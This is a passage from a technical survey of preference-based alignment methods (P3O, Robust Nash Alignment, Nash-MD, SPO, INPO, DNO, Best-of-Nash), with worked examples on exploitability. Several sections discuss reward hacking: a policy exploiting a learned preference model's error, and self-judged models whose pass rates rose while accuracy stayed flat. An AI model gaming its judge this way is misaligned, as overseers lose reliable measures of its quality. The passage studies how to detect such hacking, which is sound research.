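The guarantee excludes competitors outside the covered set, even if people would prefer their answers. If D makes up 1% of the data, "always D" multiplies D's probability by 100 and meets the sufficient condition only for $C=10{,}000$. The guarantee also concerns only the preferences of the people who labelled the data, and its proof omits the KL penalties.

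The earlier guarantees for unrestricted pessimism need data that compare the chosen policy with every possible response. In the three-response example, no policy meets that requirement, so the guarantees are vacuous.

### How P3O works

Finding the exact solution is impractical for a language model. Gupta and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called pessimistic preference-based policy optimization (P3O), which trains the policy against a second preference model $Q$ that tries to make it lose. With the sign of the last term corrected, the objective is

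$$J(\pi,Q)=Q(\pi\succ\pi_{\mathrm{mix}})-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

The policy maximizes $J$ and the preference model minimizes it. The last term replaces the uncertainty set, since it charges $Q$ for departing from $\hat P$ on pairs like those in the data. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward $Q$ for departing from $\hat P$.) Training starts with the policy equal to the reference and $Q$ equal to $\hat P$. Each step then does the following:

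1. It forms the opponent $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}\propto\bar\pi^{\,1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{data}}^{\,\alpha}$, where $\bar\pi$ is a running average of past policies and $\alpha$ sets the pull toward the data.
2. It changes the policy to win more often against this opponent under $Q$.
3. It changes $Q$ to make the policy win less often, as far as the $\lambda$ term allows.
4. It moves the running average slightly toward the new policy.

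In the running example, the policy starts to favour D because $\hat P$ overestimates its win rate. Few pairs in the data involve D, so $Q$ can lower D's win rate with little penalty, which removes the incentive to favour D. Lowering A's win rate against B would incur a much larger penalty.

This protection depends on the policy differing from its running average. If both have settled on D, the win rate is one half under every $Q$, so only the $\lambda$ term still affects $Q$, pulling it back to $\hat P$. Apart from the KL penalty, "always D" is then a fixed point of the algorithm. In the experiments, the average moves by only 0.25% per step, which gives $Q$ time to adjust before this happens.

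The guarantee for $\hat\pi$ does not apply to P3O. Replacing the worst opponent with $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}$ gives an upper bound on the original objective, and a policy can score well on this bound even when its true worst case is poor.

### The experiments with P3O

Gupta and colleagues tested P3O on two tasks. In the first, a T5 model with 770 million parameters summarized Reddit posts, and the preference model had 3 billion parameters. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter model based on PaLM continued conversations as a helpful assistant, with a preference model of the same size. They also tested PRPO, a version of P3O that uses a Bradley-Terry reward. They compared these with three methods that don't use pessimism: DPO, the basic reinforcement learning method REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that plays the policy against a running average of its past versions.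 Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders.

On summarization, P3O and PRPO beat the reference policy more often than the other methods did, and P3O did better than PRPO. DPO got substantially worse with longer training. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on the learned model but lower with Gemini as the judge, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote long summaries, while P3O and PRPO settled at the average length of the preferred summaries in the data. However, Gemini was prompted to prefer "very short" summaries, which may explain part of the advantage of P3O and PRPO.

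On the helpfulness task, models trained with REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers 40–50% longer than models trained with P3O and PRPO did. The REINFORCE model formatted nearly all its answers as lists, and the Nash-EMA model more than half. In one sample, a user thanks the assistant for a link to photos of a lake. The P3O model replies "You're welcome", while the Nash-EMA model writes a paragraph about the Caspian Sea.

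Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O against the reference, and P3O did not beat it head to head. Gemini, the judge, favored long answers and lists, as the learned preference model did. When a new prompt told Gemini to favor answers that were helpful but not too wordy, P3O and PRPO won by a wide margin. The ranking on this task therefore depends on the judge's instructions, and no people compared the answers.

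These runs used $\alpha=0$ because the reference and data policies were similar, so they test the adversarial preference model but not the explicit restriction on the opponent. Gupta and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5 when tuning both tasks, but they report results for the restriction only in small games with three responses and 500 comparisons. With $\alpha=0.1$, the policy did best when the rarely sampled response was bad. When that response was good, ignoring the uncertainty could work better, because a few comparisons were enough to reveal its quality. The score counted only opponents that the data covered, so it did not penalize a policy for losing to a response that was almost absent from the data.

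### Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, keep the opponent unrestricted and limit how far the preferences can move. For each prompt, their ambiguity set contains every relation $Q$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{kl}\big(Q_{ij},\hat P_{ij}\big)\le\rho,\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

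where $Q_{ij}$ is the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The policy maximizes its worst-case payoff over all opponents and all relations in this set, with the usual KL penalties. If the set contains the true relation, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true payoff. This bound can be well below one half.

All pairs share the budget $\rho$, so an adversary can concentrate it where it does the most damage. Near even odds, changing a preference by $s$ uses about $2s^2$ of the budget. Erasing a 52% majority uses only 0.0008, so the policy learns not to rely on such slim majorities. Large errors need a much larger budget. In the running example, lowering D's win probability from 0.6 to the true 0.2 uses 0.33 per pair, or 1.0 for all three, so the guarantee does not apply when $\rho$ is below 1.0.

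The exact problem is hard because of the opponent's KL penalty. Without the penalty, we could treat each single response as the opponent and find the worst relation for it, which is an easy calculation. With the penalty, the opponent's best reply is a mixture of responses that changes with the relation. Substituting that reply leaves a concave function to minimize over the set of relations, and its minimum may be anywhere on the set's boundary. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. The worst-case opponent also differs from the policy, so training needs a second policy.

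Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve a substitute game with four players. The leader is the policy they want, the follower is its opponent, and a third player chooses the relation $Q$. The fourth sets a price $\gamma$ for exceeding the budget. If $V$ is the ordinary regularized payoff under $Q$, the substitute payoff is

$$V+\gamma\Big(\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{kl}(Q_{ij},\hat P_{ij})-\rho\Big).$$

The leader and the player that sets $\gamma$ maximize this payoff, and the other two minimize it. All four update at the same time, using their latest gradients to predict the next ones. Keeping $\gamma$ at or above a minimum $\gamma_{\min}\ge1/(4\tau)$ gives the game the structure that the convergence proof needs.

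After $T$ steps, the average of the leader's policies has a worst-case value within $O(1/\sqrt T)+\rho\gamma_{\min}$ of the best possible. The second term is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$ and does not shrink with more training. With $\rho=0.2$ and $\tau=0.05$, values from one of the experiments, it is at least 1, so the bound does not constrain win rates. A further condition on the price removes this term. The number of steps the theory requires also grows exponentially in $1/\tau$.

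Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees. The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses whose preferences formed a cycle. One preference in each cycle was 1.5 to 4 percentage points from a tie, and the other two were 25 to 40 points away. When the training and test radii matched, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than the ordinary equilibrium on every prompt. The average gain was 0.016 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.049 at 0.4. But at a test radius of 0.05, which allowed only small errors, the policy trained at 0.4 was worse than the ordinary equilibrium on every prompt.

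The second experiment used 8,000 openings of film reviews, with eight possible continuations each and three simulated groups of annotators. The robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the ordinary equilibrium under 77–99% of randomly perturbed relations. This share was highest for the smallest perturbations, so the robust policy probably had much of its advantage before any perturbation. The share also doesn't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones.

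The third experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It used a sampled version of the algorithm, and the theorems do not cover that version. The table shows how often three outside judges preferred the model's summaries of 1,000 posts to those of an ordinary Nash method. One set of runs used PairRM, a pairwise model that can represent cycles, and the other used a Bradley-Terry model.

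| Preference model in training | Radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| PairRM | 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.01 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.8% |

Sampling error is about 3 points, so most of these are real wins. The effect of the radius is less clear. For Nemotron, a larger radius raised the win rate by 24 points with PairRM and lowered it by 20 with Bradley-Terry. Differences between training runs could produce such swings, so the table gives little guidance on choosing $\rho$.

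### Hedging against bad outcomes

A policy can have a good average win rate and still do badly against some responses or for some people. The risk-sensitive preference games of Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst third of cases.

Suppose a new response, F, ties with each of A, B and C. Against an even mixture of the three, F and A both average a 50% win rate. But in A's worst third of cases, when the opponent answers C, A wins only 30% of the time, while F still wins 50%. F and A therefore score equally in the ordinary game, but F scores higher in the risk-sensitive game. The same method can also weigh outcomes across groups of annotators, to distinguish a response that half the people love and half reject from one that everybody finds acceptable.

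Most such measures are nonlinear, so the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant. One policy can still play both sides. Adding a constant to every outcome shifts the measure by the same constant, so both players rank their responses the same way. Horwitz and colleagues report no statistically significant drop in win rate and consistently better safety results.

These games do not by themselves protect against errors in the learned model. When $\hat P$ gives D a 0.6 chance of beating each of the others, D looks strong and safe, and weighing bad outcomes more heavily makes it look even better.

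### Choosing how much to hedge

| Method | What it hedges against | Cost in ordinary performance | Who sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Relations that fit the data | None on summaries; no gain over Nash-EMA on helpfulness under the original prompt | The developers, who tuned $\lambda$ using the evaluation judge |
| Robust Nash Alignment | Relations within $\rho$ of the estimate | Worse than the ordinary equilibrium if $\rho$ is too large | Domain experts or users, or a statistical bound |
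| Risk-sensitive games | Bad outcomes under the learned relation | No significant drop in win rate | Whoever chooses the risk measure |

Tuning $\lambda$ with a judge makes the degree of caution depend on that judge's preferences. Gupta and colleagues instead used the smallest uncertainty set that contained the true relation in their small games. They could do this only because they had chosen that relation themselves.

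Caution may also do harm later in training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, in *Pessimism’s Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then continued training it online against a set of learned rewards. Reward hacking did more damage in the second stage when the first had been more conservative. They attribute this partly to the conservative policies giving less varied answers. Conservatism here meant a stronger KL penalty, so the result may not apply to methods that hedge over preferences.

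A statistical rule for the radius works only if annotators have compared the same pairs many times. With 100 judgments on each of the six pairs in the running example, a radius of about 0.06 would cover sampling error with 95% probability. Most datasets have one comparison per prompt, so the radius depends on assumptions about how preferences generalize across prompts.

The judgments can also contain systematic error, in addition to sampling error. If annotators skim padded answers and therefore overrate D, the true relation lies at a distance of 1.0, about 16 times this radius. More judgments of the same kind would shrink the radius but not the distance. Dealing with this bias requires either annotators who read the answers carefully or a radius chosen to allow for it.

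## Running the algorithm and identifying the policy its guarantee covers

An algorithm for the preference game produces a sequence of policies, and its convergence theorem applies to one policy built from that sequence, such as the last policy or a mixture of all of them. Developers often release a different policy from the one the theorem covers. Even perfect convergence does not correct errors in the preference model $\hat P$, so most of the examples below set $\hat P = P$ to isolate the solver's errors.

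### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to find the regularized equilibrium $\pi_\tau$. MD stands for mirror descent, a method that improves a policy in steps and charges each step for its KL divergence from a starting point. With step size $\eta$, one step from the current policy $\pi_t$ works as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference by averaging their log-probabilities, which gives the geometric mixture $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
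2. Find the win rate $P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)$ of every response against this mixture.
3. Raise the probability of responses that win: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$.

Suppose only A, B and C from the running example are available, the reference policy gives them equal probability, $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=1$. The current policy gives A 80% and B and C 10% each. The algorithm first mixes this policy with the reference, and the resulting mixture gives A 76.5% and B and C 11.8% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 37% and C 63%. The updated policy therefore gives A 76.3%, B 10.3% and C 13.4%.

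The proof rests on one inequality, which holds at every step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

The first term shrinks the divergence, and the second is the cost of taking a finite step. Larger steps increase both effects, so the step size has to fall over time. With $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, induction gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

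If the bound holds at step $t$, the next divergence is at most $\frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)}\big[\frac{t}{t+1}+\frac{1}{t+2}\big]$, and the bracket is below 1.

At $\tau=0.1$, the bound guarantees a divergence of 0.1 after about 8,000 exact steps. The divergence between the reference policy and the equilibrium is at most 5 at this $\tau$, so for the first 160 steps the bound is no better than the one already known for the reference policy. These are worst-case figures. In the example with A, B and C, a constant step size of 1 cuts the divergence tenfold every 12 steps once the policy is close to the equilibrium.

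The theorem applies to the last policy, so earlier ones don't have to be stored. But that policy converges to the regularized equilibrium, which can be far from a minimax winner. If the reference gives A 98% and B and C 1% each, the regularized equilibrium at $\tau=0.1$ still gives A 93%. An opponent with no regularization penalty can always answer C, so this policy has an exploitability of 0.19 even after perfect convergence. At $\tau=0.01$ the exploitability falls to 0.02, but the bound then guarantees a divergence of 0.1 only after 800,000 steps.

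For a language model, nobody can compute the win rate of every possible text. The neural version of Nash-MD therefore samples one response $y$ from the policy and one response $y'$ from the opponent. It then changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The opponent only approximates the geometric mixture, because normalizing the exact mixture would require a sum over all texts. The theorem does not extend to this approximate version. Sampling from the approximation is still slow. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

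### Why the average can converge when the last policy does not

Swamy and colleagues remove both the reference and the mixture in self-play preference optimization (SPO). The policy plays against itself, and its update can come from any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The standard choice is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,m(y,\pi_t)}}{Z_t},$$

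where $m(y,\pi_t)$ is the margin of $y$ over the current policy and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The guarantee applies to $\bar\pi$, the uniform mixture of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$. For this update the proof is short. Taking logarithms and adding up all $T$ steps gives

$$\log\pi_{T+1}(y) = \log\pi_1(y) + \eta\,T\,m(y,\bar\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Z_t.$$

The left side is never positive. The margins average zero under $\pi_t$ and span a range of at most 1, so $\log Z_t\le\eta^2/8$ by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities. Hence

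$$m(y,\bar\pi) \le \frac{\log(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The largest of these margins is the exploitability of $\bar\pi$. If every response starts with a probability of at least 1%, the best step size brings the exploitability below 0.05 after about 920 rounds. A response with an initial probability of $e^{-100}$ would raise the number of rounds to 20,000.

The individual policies need not converge. Take A, B and C again, with $\eta=0.1$, and start at 98% A and 1% each for B and C. C does best against a policy that mostly answers A, so the policy moves toward C. Then B does best, then A again. One lap takes nearly 1,400 steps:

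| Step | Current policy | Exploitability of the current policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 98% A | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| About 460 | 98% C | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| About 920 | 98% B | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| About 1,390 | 98% A | 0.19 | Below 0.001 |

After 10,000 steps, or about seven laps, the exploitability of the average is at most 0.007. The current policy's exploitability still moves between about 0.07 and 0.19, and is above 0.15 about two thirds of the time, so a checkpoint saved at an arbitrary step is likely to be highly exploitable. Running longer doesn't fix this. The margins of A, B and C over any policy sum to zero, so each step divides the product of their probabilities by $Z_t^3$, which is at least 1. The product is largest at the even mixture and can never rise, so the policy never spirals in toward that mixture.

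Swamy and colleagues assume that the set of policies is convex, so the mixture counts as a single policy. Neural networks of a fixed architecture don't generally form a convex set, and averaging the weights of several networks does not average their output probabilities. To use the mixture exactly, one would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response.

### Guarantees for the last policy

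A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference and can turn the circle into an inward spiral. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), use this to keep self-play against the current policy, which is much easier to sample than Nash-MD's mixture. Each round draws pairs of responses from $\pi_t$, asks the judge for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimizes

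$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The paper writes $\eta$ for the inverse of the step size used here. As in IPO, the result of a single comparison can replace the difference between two win rates, so the method doesn't need to estimate a win rate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the minimizer is the exact mirror-descent step. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts INPO to image generators with a logistic loss, which favours the right ordering but does not reproduce the exact step.

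The last policy of INPO satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{32\,\max(B\tau,1)^2}{\tau^2(T+1)},$$

if no log-ratio between a policy and the reference exceeds $B$. Exact steps that start at the reference meet this condition with $B=1/\tau$, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. At $\tau=0.1$, the bound then needs 32,000 rounds to reach a divergence of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ran three. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.5% for repeated DPO with the same preference model, but the theorem does not explain this gain.

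With finite data, INPO may also fail to find the right responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round unless the total number of comparisons exceeds roughly $\tfrac{\delta}{4}e^{1/(4\tau)}$. With $\delta=0.05$, this threshold is about 900 million comparisons for $\tau=0.01$ but less than one for $\tau=0.1$, so the result is a concern only when the penalty is weak. This happens because INPO compares only responses that the current policy already tends to produce. The paper's method, ENPO, adds a second policy that searches for opponents whose comparisons the data cover poorly, and it removes the exponential dependence on $1/\tau$.

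These proofs all treat the policy as a freely adjustable list of probabilities or assume that the policy class contains the exact updates. Tiapkin and colleagues instead analyze gradient steps on a policy's parameters. They show that this form of self-play, which is equivalent to running IPO on fresh samples, converges in the last iterate if the KL penalty is strong enough. The proof requires the gradient to be large enough to improve the policy whenever it is exploitable. This condition holds for a softmax over a table of scores and some other parameterizations, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model. When the policy depends on a prompt, the general guarantee needs about 16 times as many comparisons to halve the error.

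The proximal-point method does not need a strong KL penalty, because its second penalty, for moving away from the previous round's policy, makes each round's game easier to solve. The divergence from $\pi_\tau$ then shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor of $2\varepsilon/\tau^2$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how inexactly each round solves its game. At $\tau=0.1$ the floor is $200\,\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon=0.0005$ is enough to leave a divergence of 0.1. Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the previous round's policy with a moving average of the network's weights. When used to train a 4-billion-parameter model, it won 56% of comparisons with online IPO, as judged by a separate model.

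Extragradient methods stabilize self-play in another way. They take a trial step, measure preferences at the resulting policy, and use those measurements to update the original policy. Tiapkin and colleagues found that this was not enough to stabilize a neural network on a synthetic preference game. They also note that the published policy-gradient version requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical for text.

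The table compares these methods, along with DNO, which the next part describes.

| Method | Opponent | What converges | Target | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of the current policy and the reference | Last iterate | Regularized equilibrium | Exact steps |
| SPO | Current policy | Average iterate | Minimax winner | No-regret updates, convex policy class |
| DNO, theoretical version | Current policy | Average iterate | Minimax winner | Accurate steps that the policy class can represent |
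| INPO | Current policy | Last iterate; also the average, more slowly | Regularized equilibrium | Exact steps, bounded log-ratios |
| Self-play policy gradient | Current policy | Last iterate | Regularized equilibrium | Informative gradients, strong enough penalty, growing batches |
| Proximal point | Current policy, with an extra penalty | Last iterate | Regularized equilibrium | Informative gradients, growing batches |
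| Extragradient | Policy after a trial step | Last iterate | Regularized equilibrium | Uniform samples over responses in the policy-gradient version |
| ENPO | Earlier policies and an exploring policy | Total error over the rounds grows more slowly than their number | Regularized equilibrium | Finite policy class that contains the updates, bounded log-ratios |

### From the theorem's policy to the released one

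The policy released in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO) differs from the one its theorem covers. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) start from the SPO update. Their theoretical algorithm returns the uniform mixture of all its policies, which they consider unrealistic to deploy. The practical version instead returns the single checkpoint that does best on validation data.

The practical version also changes the update. Let $r_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t)$ be the win rate of $y$ against the current policy, and $g(y)=\log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y))$ the change in its log-probability. For each pair of responses, theoretical DNO fits the policy so that

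$$\sigma\Big(\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\eta}\Big) \approx \sigma\big(r_t(y)-r_t(y')\big).$$

The right side is the target weight, which cannot exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The practical version uses the DPO loss, which amounts to a target weight of 1 for the winner.

Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling. Multiplying both the win-rate difference and $1/\eta$ by a constant $c$ leaves the solution unchanged but pushes the target weight toward 1. For a difference of 0.5, the weight is 0.62 without rescaling and 0.993 with $c=10$. A larger $c$ requires more data for the same accuracy, so they train only on pairs with a large difference in quality.

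Replacing 0.993 with 1 still affects the update. The exact target is $g(y)-g(y')=0.5\,\eta$. If the same response wins every time, no finite difference satisfies a target of 1, so the size of the update depends on when training stops.

The practical version also uses ratings instead of measured win rates. GPT-4-Turbo rated five sampled answers and one of its own, presented side by side, on a six-point scale for qualities such as correctness and conciseness. In the theory, a response's score has to change with the policy. For example, C should score 0.7 when the policy always answers A and 0.3 when it always answers B. But a rating for correctness may depend little on the other answers in the list. If the rating doesn't change with the policy, training maximizes a fixed score, and a cycle in the preferences doesn't affect the result.

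The trained network also only approximates the exact update. Rosset and colleagues bound the distance between the two in one round, and the bound shrinks with more data if the samples cover both policies well. They expect the errors of successive rounds to add to the error of the SPO guarantee, but they do not prove a combined bound.

In Rosset and colleagues' largest run, six rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 11% to 33%. The length-controlled win rate peaked after round six, the ordinary win rate after round five, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, after round two, so the best checkpoint depended on the measure. None of these scores measures exploitability. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update beats its predecessor, but that alone doesn't rule out cycling, because every step of the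 circle through C, B and A also beats the one before it.

Six copies of such a model take up about 84 gigabytes, so storing the mixture would have been feasible. But after only six rounds, the SPO bound on exploitability is 0.62 even if every response starts with a probability of at least 1%, which is uninformative because exploitability can't exceed 0.5. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented practical DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* but never tested the mixture.

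Even when a policy meets its theorem's conditions, the guarantee holds only on average over the training prompts. An exploitability of 0.02 may mean 0.02 on every prompt, or 0.2 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest. Users may also ask questions that differ from the training prompts.

### Decoding changes the policy

The theorems describe a policy that samples from its full distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same response every time. Suppose training produces an almost perfect policy that puts 34% on A and 33% each on B and C, with an exploitability of 0.002. If the first token determines which response follows, greedy decoding always produces A, and the exploitability rises to 0.2. Greedy decoding does no harm when a Condorcet winner exists and the policy favours it. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every response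 loses to some other response.

Lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution before sampling, has a milder effect. In the uneven cycle from earlier, the minimax winner gives C a probability of two thirds and A and B one sixth each. If the first token again determines the response, a temperature of 0.7 raises C's probability to 78% and the exploitability from 0 to 0.035, compared with 0.1 under greedy decoding.

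Decoding settings also affect training. Rosset and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least probable tokens, so the opponent in their comparisons was a sharpened version of the policy. A guarantee for a mixed policy applies to a deployed system only if the system samples from that policy as the theorem assumes.

### Solving the game for each prompt

Best-of-Nash avoids training the policy altogether. Hosseini and colleagues compute an equilibrium when a prompt arrives:

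1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy.
2. Ask the preference model to compare every pair, which gives an $N\times N$ matrix of probabilities $\hat P_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$.
3. Find the response probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ that solve the linear program
$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j p_j\,\hat P_{ji} \ge v \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_j p_j = 1, \quad p_j\ge0.$$
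4. Draw the answer from these probabilities.

Here $v$ is the win rate against the strongest of the $N$ responses, so the solution is a minimax winner among them. With 64 samples, each prompt requires 2,016 pairwise comparisons. The solver works on a short list of probabilities, so it can find the equilibrium exactly, with no checkpoint to choose. The same paper's Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated updates to these probabilities and returns the average over the iterations. Storing that average takes 64 numbers, whereas averaging the policies from a training run requires many copies of a network.

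The guarantee covers each prompt separately, and it holds under the true preferences. It concerns the policy averaged over the random draw of the $N$ samples, against every competitor, including responses that were not in the sample. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of $\hat P$ on pairs from the reference, and $C=\max_y 1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{DualGap} \le 3\,\bar\varepsilon\,C \quad\text{when}\quad N \ge 4\,C\log(2/\bar\varepsilon).$$

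If the reference chooses evenly among four responses, $C$ is 4. A guaranteed gap of 0.1, or an exploitability of 0.05, then requires an average error of about 0.008 and 88 samples. For a language model, $C$ is 1 divided by the probability of its rarest possible text, so the bound is useful only for prompts with very few possible answers. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

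An error on a rare response can therefore make the policy much more exploitable. Suppose the reference gives D 1% and A, B and C 33% each, and the learned model again gives D a 0.6 chance of beating each of the others. Whenever D is among the samples, the linear program puts all its probability on D. With 64 samples this happens 47% of the time, so the system answers D that often and has a true exploitability of about 0.14. With eight samples, D would appear only 8% of the time. The number of samples limits how far the policy can follow $\hat P$, much as the KL penalty does in training.

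In the experiments, Best-of-Nash with 64 samples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 63% to 74% on summaries, and from 24% to 49% on instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each test used 100 prompts and a language model as judge. These results do not test the guarantee, because a win rate against one fixed set of answers does not measure exploitability.

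## Measuring exploitability and telling it apart from hacking

When a policy trains by playing against itself, its average score can't be used to detect overoptimization. Swamy and colleagues reward each response with the share of the policy's other samples that it beats. Every win for one sample is a loss for another, so the average is always one half. Suppose training in the running example starts from an even mixture of the four responses and uses the learned model $\hat P$, which overrates D. At the start, D wins 57.5% of its comparisons under $\hat P$ and A, B and C win 47.5% each, which averages 50%. Once training has moved all the probability to D, D ties with itself, and the average is still 50%. The average would also stay at 50% in a run that reached the true minimax winner.

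When a judge marks single answers as right or wrong, its pass rate can be compared with accuracy to detect hacking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3 models answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged their own answers without a reference solution, and trained on the verdicts. Over five rounds the pass rate climbed to about 0.9, while accuracy on a checked sample stayed flat. Pairwise self-play has no such pass rate to compare with accuracy.

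Win rate against a fixed opponent can change as the policy trains, but it still depends on the judge. In each round, *S-SPPO* (2026) picks the checkpoint with the highest average win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM, the preference model that also labels its training pairs. Held-out prompts show whether the gains carry over to new questions, but they cannot expose an error in PairRM, because a policy that exploits the error also wins on those prompts.

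### Four combinations of learned and true exploitability

Telling hacking apart from ordinary undertraining takes two numbers, exploitability under the learned preferences and exploitability under the true ones. In the running example both are easy to calculate for a policy that gives D a share $d$ and splits the rest evenly among A, B and C. Its strongest true competitor is any of A, B and C, and its strongest learned competitor is D, so

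$$\mathrm{Expl}_P = 0.3\,d, \qquad \mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P} = 0.1\,(1-d).$$

The table counts an exploitability of up to 0.05 as low.

| | Low true exploitability | High true exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low learned exploitability** | Success. No policy in this example | Hacking. "Always D" (learned 0, true 0.3), and every $d$ from 1/2 up |
| **High learned exploitability** | Unfinished optimization that happens to do no harm. Even mixture of A, B and C (learned 0.1, true 0), and every $d$ up to 1/6 | Unfinished and also poor. Even mixture of all four (0.075 on both), "always A" (0.2 on both) |

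No policy falls in the top left cell, even if it treats A, B and C unequally. If D has a share $d$, the learned exploitability is at least $0.1(1-d)$, because D is one of the possible competitors. The true exploitability is at least $0.3d$, because the policy's margins against A, B and C average $-0.3d$. Three times the learned exploitability plus the true exploitability is therefore at least 0.3, so a policy with a learned exploitability of 0.05 has a true exploitability of at least 0.15. Only a better preference model can fill the cell. If $\hat P$ gave D less than an even chance against the others, the mixture of A, B and C would have an exploitability of zero under both relations.

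In the bottom left cell, someone who sees only the learned number would wrongly keep training, because the even mixture of A, B and C looks unfinished. More training would move it toward D. In the bottom right cell, the levels alone don't show whether to continue. Training from the even mixture of all four lowers the learned number but raises the true one, so it helps to measure both at several checkpoints.

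### Searching for a strong competitor

A computer can check every response in a small game, but not for a language model. Games researchers faced the same problem earlier. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes how poker researchers settled for a local search that gives a lower bound on exploitability, and proposes training the competitor by reinforcement learning instead. The amount of training the competitor needs before it wins is also informative.

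In the preference game, the competitor's training problem is an ordinary one. With the evaluated policy $\pi$ frozen, each response $y$ has a fixed reward, its win rate $P(y\succ\pi)$. A measurement can go as follows:

1. **Sample competitors.** For each prompt, draw candidates from the reference policy, earlier checkpoints and unrelated models. Compare each with several of the policy's answers and keep the one that wins most often.
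2. **Train a competitor.** Freeze the policy and train a copy of it, or another model, to beat it. Record the number of steps and the KL penalty, since a weak search makes any policy look good.
3. **Play a pool.** Let all checkpoints and competitors play one another, and read each policy's worst result instead of its average.
4. **Change the judge and search again.** Use a judge that had no part in training, and have people compare the policy with the strongest competitors found.

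The second search in step 4 is essential. Suppose training has produced "always D". Under $\hat P$, nothing beats D, so the best any competitor can do is also answer D. An independent judge then scores the two as tied, and the hacked policy appears to be a minimax winner. A new search, or a pool that contains A, shows that A beats D 80% of the time.

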